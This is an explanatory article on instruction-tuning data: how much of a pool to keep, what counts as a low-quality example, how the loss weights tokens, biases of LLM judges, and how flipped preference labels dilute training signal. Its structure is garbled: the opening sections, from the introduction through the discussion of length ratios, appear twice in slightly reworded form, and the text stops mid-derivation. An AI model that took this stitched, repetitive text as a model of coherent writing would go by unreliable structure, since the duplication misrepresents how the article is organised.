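# How much instruction data to use in fine-tuning, and how much harm low-quality examples do

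## Instruction tuning, data shares and data quality

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is a stage of training that teaches a language model to do what users ask. The training data consists of example requests, each paired with a good answer. Developers write the examples by hand, collect them from websites or generate them with another language model, and the quality varies a good deal. Developers therefore need to know how much of the available data to train on, and how many poor examples a training set can hold before the model gets worse. The answers depend partly on how researchers define a share of the data, how they define a poor example, and how they measure the result.

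### From pretraining to preference training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

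Instruction tuning follows pretraining and still trains the model to predict the next token, but on requests and answers. Its public datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Alpaca, with 52,002 pairs generated by an OpenAI model; DollyV2, with 15,000 pairs written by people; and LIMA, with 1,000 hand-picked training examples.

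The next stage, preference training, uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. Preference data can be bad because the worse answer in a pair is marked as better, and the fraction of pairs with this error is called the noise rate.

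Lambert adds a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. The order of the stages is no longer fixed. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of open models whose 375-billion-parameter flagship was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text. The team then trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged them, and only then ran supervised fine-tuning, on 330 billion tokens, to fill the remaining gaps. Most experiments on data quality use far smaller sets and start from a base model, so their results may not apply to a recipe like this one.

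### The instruction-tuning loss

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write out the quantity that ordinary instruction tuning minimises. Take *N* examples, where example *i* has a prompt *P<sub>i</sub>* and an answer of |*R<sub>i</sub>*| tokens, *r<sub>i,1</sub>*, *r<sub>i,2</sub>* and so on. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log p_\theta\left(r_{i,j}\mid P_i, r_{i,1},\ldots,r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}$$

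The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to the next token of the example answer, given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. So the loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens. If a two-token answer gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or about 1.04. A model that gave both tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The sum doesn't include prompt tokens.

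The formula has no term for quality, so training raises the probability of every answer in the set, including the wrong ones. Each answer's weight also depends on its length in tokens, although people usually measure data by the number of examples. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 examples are bad and have answers of 50 tokens, while the good answers have 250. The bad examples make up 20% of the set but under 5% of the answer tokens. The share of bad examples is therefore only a rough guide to their weight in training, unless good and bad answers are about the same length.

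### Three quantities called a share

The share kept is the fraction of all available examples (the pool) that a developer selects for training. Papers also call it the sampling rate or selection ratio. A developer who trains on 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples keeps 5%. The share of bad examples is the fraction of the training set that is of low quality. A third share is the fraction of the training set made up of one type of data, as in a mix of 30% mathematics and 70% conversation. A developer can change the mix without changing the other two shares.

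How the share of bad examples changes with the share of data kept depends on the selection method. If 30% of the examples in a pool are bad, a random 5% or 50% of the pool will also be about 30% bad. A perfect selector, which ranks every good example above every bad one, includes no bad examples until the share kept passes 70%. At 90% kept, bad examples make up 20/90 of the training set, or 22%. Real selectors, such as the ChatGPT ratings used to build the AlpaGasus dataset, will usually fall between random and perfect selection.

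A result like "5% of the data beats all of it" is hard to interpret because the other 95% may have contained harmful examples or been mostly repetition, or the chosen 5% may have happened to resemble the test. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that the same retained fraction can come from removing duplicates, filtering for quality or matching a target task. Part of the remedy is a random baseline, a model trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool. If it does as well as the model trained on the selected 5%, the selection contributed nothing.

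### Adding bad examples and replacing good ones

Experiments on bad data use two similar-sounding designs. Given 10,000 good examples, a researcher can either add 2,000 bad ones or replace 2,000 of the good ones with bad ones. The table shows both designs and two control sets, with the number of training steps in one epoch (a single pass through the data) at a batch size of 100.

| Training set | Good | Bad | Share bad | Steps in one epoch |
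|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 2,000 bad examples added | 10,000 | 2,000 | 16.7% | 120 |
| 2,000 good examples replaced | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 100 |
| 2,000 good examples removed | 8,000 | 0 | 0% | 80 |

If the model gets worse after 2,000 good examples are replaced with bad ones, the cause may be the bad examples or the loss of the good ones. Training on the remaining 8,000 alone helps to separate the two effects. Adding 2,000 bad examples instead keeps all the good ones, but makes training 20% longer. If training is limited to 100 steps, the addition becomes a partial replacement, because the model sees only 10,000 examples, about 8,333 good and 1,667 bad. Luo and colleagues give the general rule that an extra example requires extra computation when the number of epochs is fixed, and can displace other data when the token budget is fixed.

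The two designs are also useful for different decisions. The effect of adding bad examples to good ones matters when deciding whether to filter a pool, while the replacement result matters when deciding whether to pay for careful answers instead of careless ones.

### What "low quality" has meant

Studies have used the label "low quality" for several different problems. An answer can be wrong, such as a mathematical solution that ends in the wrong number, or irrelevant, such as a reasonable answer to some other request. It can be sloppy, meaning roughly correct but unclear or badly organised. It can also be too short to teach much, misspelt, or harmful, such as dangerous medical advice presented as sound. Even a good example can be redundant if the set already contains near-copies of it.

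In *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of selection methods, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) define quality by integrity (the instruction and answer are complete and understandable), accuracy (the answer corresponds to the instruction) and rationality (the whole is coherent). They observe that hand-designed text statistics catch unreadable examples but cannot detect an answer paired with the wrong instruction. A pool filtered this way may contain no unreadable examples but still have many mismatched pairs.

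Some kinds of low-quality example do less damage than others. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B on long reasoning written by a larger model. They compared training on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer with training on reasoning that ended in a right one. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong answers scored higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (40.0% against 37.3%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (29.3% against 23.4%), but slightly lower on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which are useful to train on. A long solution with a wrong final answer also probably contains many sound steps, unlike a one-line false answer.

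Another approach defines quality by its effect on the trained model. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, ranked examples by four simple measures: total length, the ratio of answer length to prompt length, the rarity of the answer's words, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer. They cut each ranking into three bins with equal numbers of tokens and trained a separate model on each bin. The length ratio was the most consistent predictor of how well a model then predicted held-out answers, across two models and two datasets. Similarity in meaning looked useful on one dataset, but on the other the middle bin did best. The experiment used one random seed, and judges' scores separated the bins much less clearly. I attribute part of the length ratio's effect to quantity rather than quality, because the loss counts only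 answer tokens, so a bin with a high ratio supplies more training signal for the same token budget.

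## Instruction tuning, data shares and data quality

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is a stage of training in which a language model learns to do what a user asks by studying example requests, each paired with a good answer. Developers write the examples by hand, collect them from websites or have another language model generate them, and the quality varies a good deal. Developers therefore need to know how much of the available data to train on, and how many poor examples a training set can hold before the model gets worse. The answers depend partly on how researchers define a share of the data and a poor example, and on how they measure the result.

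### From pretraining to preference training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge but only continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

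Instruction tuning, the next stage, continues next-token training on requests and answers. The best-known public datasets for it are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Alpaca, with 52,002 pairs generated by an OpenAI model; DollyV2, with 15,000 pairs written by people; and LIMA, with 1,000 hand-picked training examples.

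Preference training follows, using preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. In either method, the worse answer in a pair can be marked as better, and the noise rate is the fraction of pairs with this error.

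Lambert adds a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. The order of the stages is no longer fixed. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of open models. The team pretrained the 375-billion-parameter flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text. They next trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged them, and only then ran supervised fine-tuning, on 330 billion tokens, to fill the remaining gaps. Many experiments on data quality use far smaller sets and start from a base model, so their numbers may not carry over to a recipe like this one.

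### The instruction-tuning loss

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write out the quantity that ordinary instruction tuning minimises. Take $N$ examples, where example $i$ has a prompt $P_i$ and an answer $R_i$ made up of the tokens $r_{i,1}, r_{i,2}$ and so on, $|R_i|$ of them in all. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log p_\theta\left(r_{i,j}\mid P_i, r_{i,1},\ldots,r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}$$

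The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token of the example answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens. If a two-token answer gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or about 1.04. A model that gave both tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Prompt tokens provide context but add nothing to the sum.

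The formula has no term for quality, so training raises the probability of every answer in the set, including the wrong ones. The formula also averages over tokens, whereas people usually count examples. If 2,000 of 10,000 examples are bad and have 50-token answers, while the good answers have 250 tokens, the bad examples make up 20% of the set but under 5% of the answer tokens. The share of bad examples is therefore only a rough guide to their weight in training, unless good and bad answers are about the same length.

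### Three quantities called a share

The share kept, also called the sampling rate or selection ratio, is the fraction of the pool used for training, where the pool is all the examples available before selection. A developer who trains on 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples keeps 5%. The share of bad examples is the fraction of the training set that is low quality, whatever the set's size. The share of a data type is its fraction of the training set, for example 30% mathematics and 70% conversation. A developer can change this mix without changing the other two shares.

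How the share of bad examples changes with the share kept depends on the method of selection. Take a pool in which 30% of the examples are bad. A random 5% of it is also about 30% bad, and so is a random half. A perfect selector, which ranks every good example above every bad one, includes no bad examples until the share kept passes 70%. At 90% kept, bad examples make up 20/90 of the training set, or 22%. Real selectors, such as the ChatGPT ratings in AlpaGasus, will usually fall between random and perfect selection.

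This makes a headline like "5% of the data beats all of it" hard to interpret. The other 95% may have contained harmful examples or been mostly repetition, or the chosen 5% may have happened to resemble the test. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, noting that the same retained fraction can come from removing duplicates, filtering for quality or matching a target task. A random baseline, which is a model trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool, partly solves this problem. If the random 5% does as well as the selected 5%, the selection contributed nothing.

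### Adding bad examples and replacing good ones

Experiments on bad data use two designs that are easy to confuse. Starting with 10,000 good examples, a researcher can either add 2,000 bad ones or replace 2,000 of the good ones with bad ones. The table shows both designs, the original set and a control, with the number of training steps in one pass through each set (an epoch) using batches of 100 examples.

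| Training set | Good | Bad | Share bad | Steps in one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 2,000 bad examples added | 10,000 | 2,000 | 16.7% | 120 |
| 2,000 good examples replaced | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 100 |
| 2,000 good examples removed | 8,000 | 0 | 0% | 80 |

If replacing 2,000 of 10,000 good examples with bad ones makes the model worse, the cause may be the bad examples or the loss of the good ones. Training on the remaining 8,000 alone helps to distinguish these explanations. Adding the 2,000 bad examples instead keeps all the good ones, but the model also trains for 20% longer. Limiting training to 100 steps turns the addition into a partial replacement, since the model then trains on 10,000 examples, about 8,333 good and 1,667 bad. Luo and colleagues give the general rule that an extra example requires more computation when the number of epochs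 is fixed, and can displace other data when the token budget is fixed.

The two designs also suit different decisions. Deciding whether to filter a pool requires knowing the effect of adding bad examples to good ones. The replacement result is the relevant one for deciding whether to pay for careful answers instead of careless ones.

### What "low quality" has meant

Researchers have used the label "low-quality" for examples with several different problems. The answer can be wrong, like a mathematical solution that ends in the wrong number, or irrelevant, like a reasonable answer to some other request. It can be roughly correct but unclear or badly organised, too short to teach much, or misspelt. It can also be harmful, such as dangerous medical advice presented as sound. Even a good example can be redundant because the set already holds near-copies of it.

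In *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of selection methods, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) define quality by integrity (the instruction and answer are complete and understandable), accuracy (the answer matches the instruction) and rationality (the whole example is coherent). They also observe that hand-made text statistics catch unreadable examples but cannot detect an answer paired with the wrong instruction. A pool filtered this way may therefore still contain many mismatched pairs.

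Some kinds of low-quality examples do less harm than others. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B on long written-out reasoning from another model, using either reasoning that ended in a wrong answer or reasoning that ended in a right one. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 37.3% for the model trained on right answers. It also scored higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (29.3% against 23.4%), but slightly lower on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which are useful to train on. A long solution with a wrong last line also probably contains many sound steps, unlike a one-line false answer.

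Quality can also be defined by its effect on the trained model. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, ranked examples by four measures: total length, the ratio of answer length to prompt length, the rarity of the answer's words, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer. They split each ranking into three bins with roughly equal numbers of tokens and trained a separate model on each bin. Across two models and two datasets, the length ratio was the most consistent predictor of how well a model predicted held-out answers. Similarity in meaning looked useful on one dataset, but on the other the middle bin did best. The experiment used one random seed, and LLM judges' scores separated the bins much less clearly. Because the loss covers only answer tokens, a bin with a high length ratio also supplies more training signal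 for the same token budget, which accounts for part of its apparent quality.

### How researchers measure the result

Tests with fixed answers are the easiest to run. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BBH has 23 hard reasoning tasks. IFEval is similar, but it uses instructions that a program can check the model has followed. Such tests are objective, but the knowledge tests among them miss much of what instruction tuning changes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that base models can score competitively on conventional benchmarks while people often dislike their answers to open questions.

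To evaluate answers to open-ended questions, researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. They usually report the win rate, the percentage of test prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. AlpacaEval computes the win rate over 805 prompts. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and a judge commonly grades each answer from 1 to 10. In their tests, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

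The early judges still had strong biases. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers in both orders, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict both times in only 23.8% of cases and GPT-4 in 65.0%. This was a hard test, because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. They also padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in the answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. A simple remedy for position bias is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

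The effect of length is harder to remove. A selector that favours long answers may produce a model that writes long answers, which the judge may then score higher for their length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the reference answers. When one GPT-4 model was told to be brief or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), length instructions alone still moved a model's length-controlled rate between 23% and 29%. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the estimate also needs both long and short answers from every model, and AlpacaEval does not check for them.

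Newer judges have different biases. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five models and found that the order of the answers had almost no effect. Three of the models favoured longer answers, one was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. The largest bias was for formatting. On a sample of pairs with the same content, four of the five judges chose the version with markdown (such as headings and bullet points) 73% to 97% of the time, against 57% for two human annotators. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges released in 2026. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. The new judges also scored padded answers lower, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored them higher. A win for longer answers in a 2023 experiment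 should therefore count for somewhat less, and a current judge might even reverse it.

### Why the number of training steps matters

A training step is one update of the model's weights after one batch of examples. The number of steps equals the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. With three epochs and batches of 64, a set of 1,000 examples gives about 47 steps, and a set of 52,000 gives about 2,440. If the model trained on the larger set is better, the cause may be the extra data or just the longer training.

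Repeating a small dataset can work much better than training once on a large one. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates at 51,200 and compared one epoch on 51,200 examples with 128 epochs on 400 of them. The models trained on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on the mathematics and science tests. The researchers drew those examples, 0.8% of the data, at random, so the gain did not come from selecting for quality. Part of the reason is that models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers before the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs.

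On more ordinary tasks, however, fresh examples can work better than repeated ones. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used data from companies' own applications. When they replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones, keeping the total number of example passes the same, the loss on held-out data fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different measures. In the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, held-out loss also rose with repetition, even as test accuracy improved. O'Neill and colleagues found that judged task quality did not decline through eight epochs, while general instruction-following did, in one case from 0.73 on IFEval after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

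A fair comparison between datasets of different sizes requires the same number of training steps, but the model then sees each example in the smaller set more often, which has its own effects. The cleanest design fixes the number of examples and the number of steps and varies only which examples are used.

Even that leaves out the computation needed to select the data. Luo and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which selection uses 20 of the 100 units of computation available. That leaves 80 units for training on the selected data, compared with about 100 for training on random data. With the extra training, random data can outperform a selected subset that did better when both were trained equally.

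## What theory predicts about bad examples

The instruction-tuning loss is simple enough that some effects of bad examples can be predicted with arithmetic. These predictions give specific numbers to compare with the later experiments, but they rest on assumptions that real training only partly meets.

### A perfect fit reproduces the mixture

Suppose that a fraction $e$ of the training answers to some kind of prompt is bad. Write $g(y\mid x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ among the good answers, and $b(y\mid x)$ for its probability among the bad ones. The training answers then follow the mixture

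$$p(y\mid x) = (1-e)\,g(y\mid x) + e\,b(y\mid x)$$

The expected loss of a model $q$ on that prompt splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log q(y\mid x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part, the entropy of the data, doesn't depend on the model. The second measures the gap between the data and the model, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $q = p$. So the model with the lowest possible loss copies the mixture, including the bad answers. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for data from several sources. The best-fitting model is the average of its sources, so answers sampled from it cannot score higher on average than the best source's answers.

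With 20% bad examples, then, one sampled answer in five is bad. If a judge gives good answers 8 points and bad ones 4, the average score falls from 8 to 7.2. The average falls linearly as $e$ grows, so even a small share of bad examples lowers it.

Developers often sample differently, though, by changing the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At 1 it samples from the distribution it learned, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest token. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer that differ in a single token. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a bad share of 30% in training gives 16% bad answers. At temperature 0 the model always gives the answer that was more common in training, which is the bad one only if $e$ is above 50%.

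### Where the 50% threshold moves

The 50% figure assumes that good and bad answers are equally varied. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out the general case. With $N$ equally likely good answers and $M$ equally likely bad ones, each good answer has probability $(1-e)/N$ and each bad one $e/M$. The likeliest single answer turns bad when

$$e > \frac{1}{1+N/M}$$

| Possible good answers | Possible bad answers | Share at which the likeliest answer turns bad |
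|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 (translations of a short sentence) | 10 | 33% |
| 2<sup>100</sup> (abstracts for a scientific paper) | 10 | practically 0% |

A stock bad answer, such as an empty reply, is therefore a problem for open-ended requests even when it is rare. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the likeliest complete answer to each of 1,000 instructions. It was empty for 70.7% of them in the base model LLaMA-7B, and for 16% in Alpaca, the version fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset. For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's likeliest answer was a placeholder meaning "no output". Chat models instead choose one token at a time, so the probabilities of 20 good answers that begin with the same word add up at that word. In ordinary use, the threshold for open-ended prompts should therefore be considerably higher than the one in the last row of the table.

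Scattered errors move the threshold in the opposite direction. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model, on invented facts written by simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of them. The experts made mistakes independently, so their wrong answers rarely matched. With 100 experts, the model's most likely answers were right more than 80% of the time, because choosing the most likely answer, as a low temperature does, works like a majority vote. Answers sampled at temperature 1 stayed near the experts' own 20%. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in chess, where a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and the researchers link this to less diverse data.

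So at low temperature, the harm from bad answers depends on whether they agree with each other. Typing errors mostly differ from one answer to the next, but people who share a misconception give the same wrong answer, and a generator model repeats its habitual mistakes. Errors in synthetic data should therefore do more harm than those of the simulated experts.

### The assumption about prompts

Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and sources that all answer the same prompts. The last assumption matters most for instruction tuning. If bad answers cluster on certain prompts, the overall share of bad examples, $e$, must be replaced by the share at each prompt, $e(x)$. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 examples are bad, and these are all the medical ones. A perfectly fitted model then gets every medical question wrong and everything else right,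 so the measured harm from 20% bad data would range from none on a test without medical questions to total failure on a purely medical one.

Clustering can also help. Abreu and colleagues show that a model trained on two sources can beat both only if each source tends to answer more of the prompts on which it is the better one. If lawyers answer the legal questions and programmers answer the coding questions, the resulting model can be better than any contributor, even though each would be a poor source outside their own subject.

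### Weighting by tokens

As already noted, the weight of bad examples in the loss depends on their length. If bad answers have $L_b$ tokens and good ones $L_g$, the bad answers' share of the tokens is

$$w = \frac{e\,L_b}{e\,L_b + (1-e)\,L_g}$$

If all tokens are equally hard to predict, 20 bad answers of 150 tokens each, mixed with 80 good answers of 600 tokens each, account for 5.9% of the loss. If the bad answers are 600 tokens long and the good ones 150, the bad answers account for half of the loss.

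The mixture result still holds in the second case, so a perfect fit gives bad answers 20% of the time in both cases, not half the time in the second. The log-probabilities of an answer's tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, and dividing the total loss by the number of tokens doesn't change which model minimizes it. Length does matter before the model reaches a perfect fit. Fine-tuning makes a limited number of updates, each an average over tokens, so long answers have more influence on whatever the examples share, such as tone and format.

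Some developers average the loss differently. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes two stages of instruction tuning. The first uses the ordinary average over tokens. The second averages within each conversation and then across conversations, so that each conversation counts equally regardless of length. The team added the second stage because using a single stage had made the model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs.

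Averaging by conversation brings the bad examples' share of the loss back to 20%, but it moves the minimum of the loss. At the first token of an answer, where the model in effect chooses between a good answer and a bad one, each example is weighted in inverse proportion to its length. The table shows the results for 20 bad and 80 good answers to the same kind of prompt, assuming that good and bad answers differ from the first token.

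| Answer lengths | Averaging | Bad share of the loss | Bad answers after a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad 150, good 600 | By token | 5.9% | 20% |
| Bad 150, good 600 | By conversation | 20% | 50% |
| Bad 600, good 150 | By token | 50% | 20% |
| Bad 600, good 150 | By conversation | 20% | 5.9% |

Short bad answers are therefore nearly harmless by one estimate and very harmful by another. Which estimate is more accurate depends on the software and on how close training has come to fitting the data perfectly.

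Some training software has weighted examples differently than its users believed. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that three popular training frameworks, OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl, averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the results. A batch of short answers therefore counted as much as a batch of long ones. Correcting this raised the average score of a mathematics model from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models, had already switched to summing the loss because of a similar problem. The effect on overall scores looks small, but in an experiment with short bad answers, the averaging error changes the weight of the examples being studied.

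### Flipped preference pairs

A bad example in preference training teaches the reverse of the truth, which makes it more costly. Suppose a careful annotator would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and random errors flip a fraction $e$ of the marks. The training data then shows A as the better answer with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

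*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a general formula for how labeling errors change the observed preference, with a separate error rate for each direction. If the error rate is 20% in both directions, a true preference of 70 to 30 appears in the data as 62 to 38. At 50% the labels carry no signal, and above that the model learns the wrong preference.

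The number of pairs needed to detect a slight preference grows with the inverse square of its size. Flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the preference by $1-2e$, so the pairs carry only $(1-2e)^2$ as much information as the same number of clean pairs. That fraction is 0.64 at a noise rate of 10%, 0.36 at 20%, 0.16 at 30% and 0.04 at 40%, so 10,000 pairs with 20% flipped carry about as much information as 3,600 clean pairs. These figures apply when the true preference is close to 50-50. For a preference of 95 to 5, 20% noise leaves only about a tenth of the information, because clean labels would have agreed almost every time. Such strong preferences are easy to learn, so the loss may matter less in practice.

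*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that when a fraction $e$ of preference labels are randomly flipped, the bound on a trained model's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$ and the number of pairs needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$. The proof covers a noise-corrected loss and assumes a known flip rate, a simplified class of models, and initial answers varied enough to learn from. Ordinary DPO, which has no such correction, would still rank each pair correctly with unlimited pairs and a noise rate under 50%, but it would underestimate the gap. At 20% noise, a preference of 90 to 10 becomes 74 to 26. Noise should therefore do most damage where pairs are scarce. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses a family of losses that includes ordinary DPO, and its guarantee depends on how the data is distributed as well as on the noise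 rate.

Real annotators don't err at random. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates errors that fall mainly on close comparisons and treats this as the more realistic model. These errors should do less harm than the formula implies, because it matters little which of two similar answers wins. Systematic errors, such as a habit of marking the longer answer as better, should do more harm, because further pairs from the same annotators repeat them. Developers also can't count on noise fading as a dataset grows. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) criticises an earlier theory because its guarantee requires the share of flipped pairs to shrink towards zero, whereas in real preference data the share stays about the same.

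### Is a wrong answer like a flipped label?

The $(1-2e)^2$ rule probably doesn't apply to instruction tuning, although people sometimes use it for training text in general. A wrong answer to an instruction is rarely the exact opposite of the right one, so it shouldn't cancel a good example the way a flipped pair does.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, offer some evidence from pretraining. They derive the same rule for flipped labels, then train small models on text in which they had corrupted between 0% and 50% of the samples. In a corrupted sample, half the tokens were blanked out (for translation) or swapped for random ones (for ordinary language modelling). They fitted the part of the loss that depends on data as

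$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}\,Q^{\gamma}}$$

where $D$ is the amount of data and $Q$ the clean share. The fitted $\gamma$ was about 0.17 to 0.19 for translation and 0.39 to 0.40 for language modelling. The researchers compare these values with theoretical exponents of 1 and 2 and conclude that the models were much more robust than theory implies.

That comparison overstates the robustness. The theoretical exponents describe how the effective amount of data changes with $Q$, and the equivalent quantity in the fitted formula is $\gamma/\beta$, which is about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for language modelling. With an exponent of 1, corrupting 20% of the samples has the same effect as removing them. That 20% loss is still far smaller than the 64% loss for flipped pairs. But random corruption has no consistent content for a model to learn, so fluent and consistent wrong answers could well do more harm.

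### How correct examples can interfere

More fine-tuning data can make a model worse even when every example is correct. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) shows this in a model small enough to solve by hand.

Each prompt in their setting lists $n$ pairs of an input vector $x$ and a number $y = w\cdot x$. The task is to infer the hidden weights $w$, which differ from prompt to prompt. The learner is a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism by which a transformer relates the parts of its input. In the main example the inputs have $d = 400$ coordinates, which can be thought of as skills. Pretraining uses unlimited prompts, but half the coordinates have a variance of only 0.1 instead of 1. The final test requires both halves. Fine-tuning uses $B$ prompts with worked intermediate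 steps. Their inputs vary mainly in the low-variance half, but also slightly, with variance $r$, in the half that the model already learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning in this model replaces the pretrained solution in every direction that the new data covers and leaves it alone elsewhere. If $r = 0$, it repairs the weak half and doesn't touch the strong one. If $r$ is small but not zero, it also refits the strong half, from data that represents that half badly. With long prompts and unlimited fine-tuning data, the squared error in each strong direction approaches

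$$\left(1-\frac{\eta}{r}\right)^2$$

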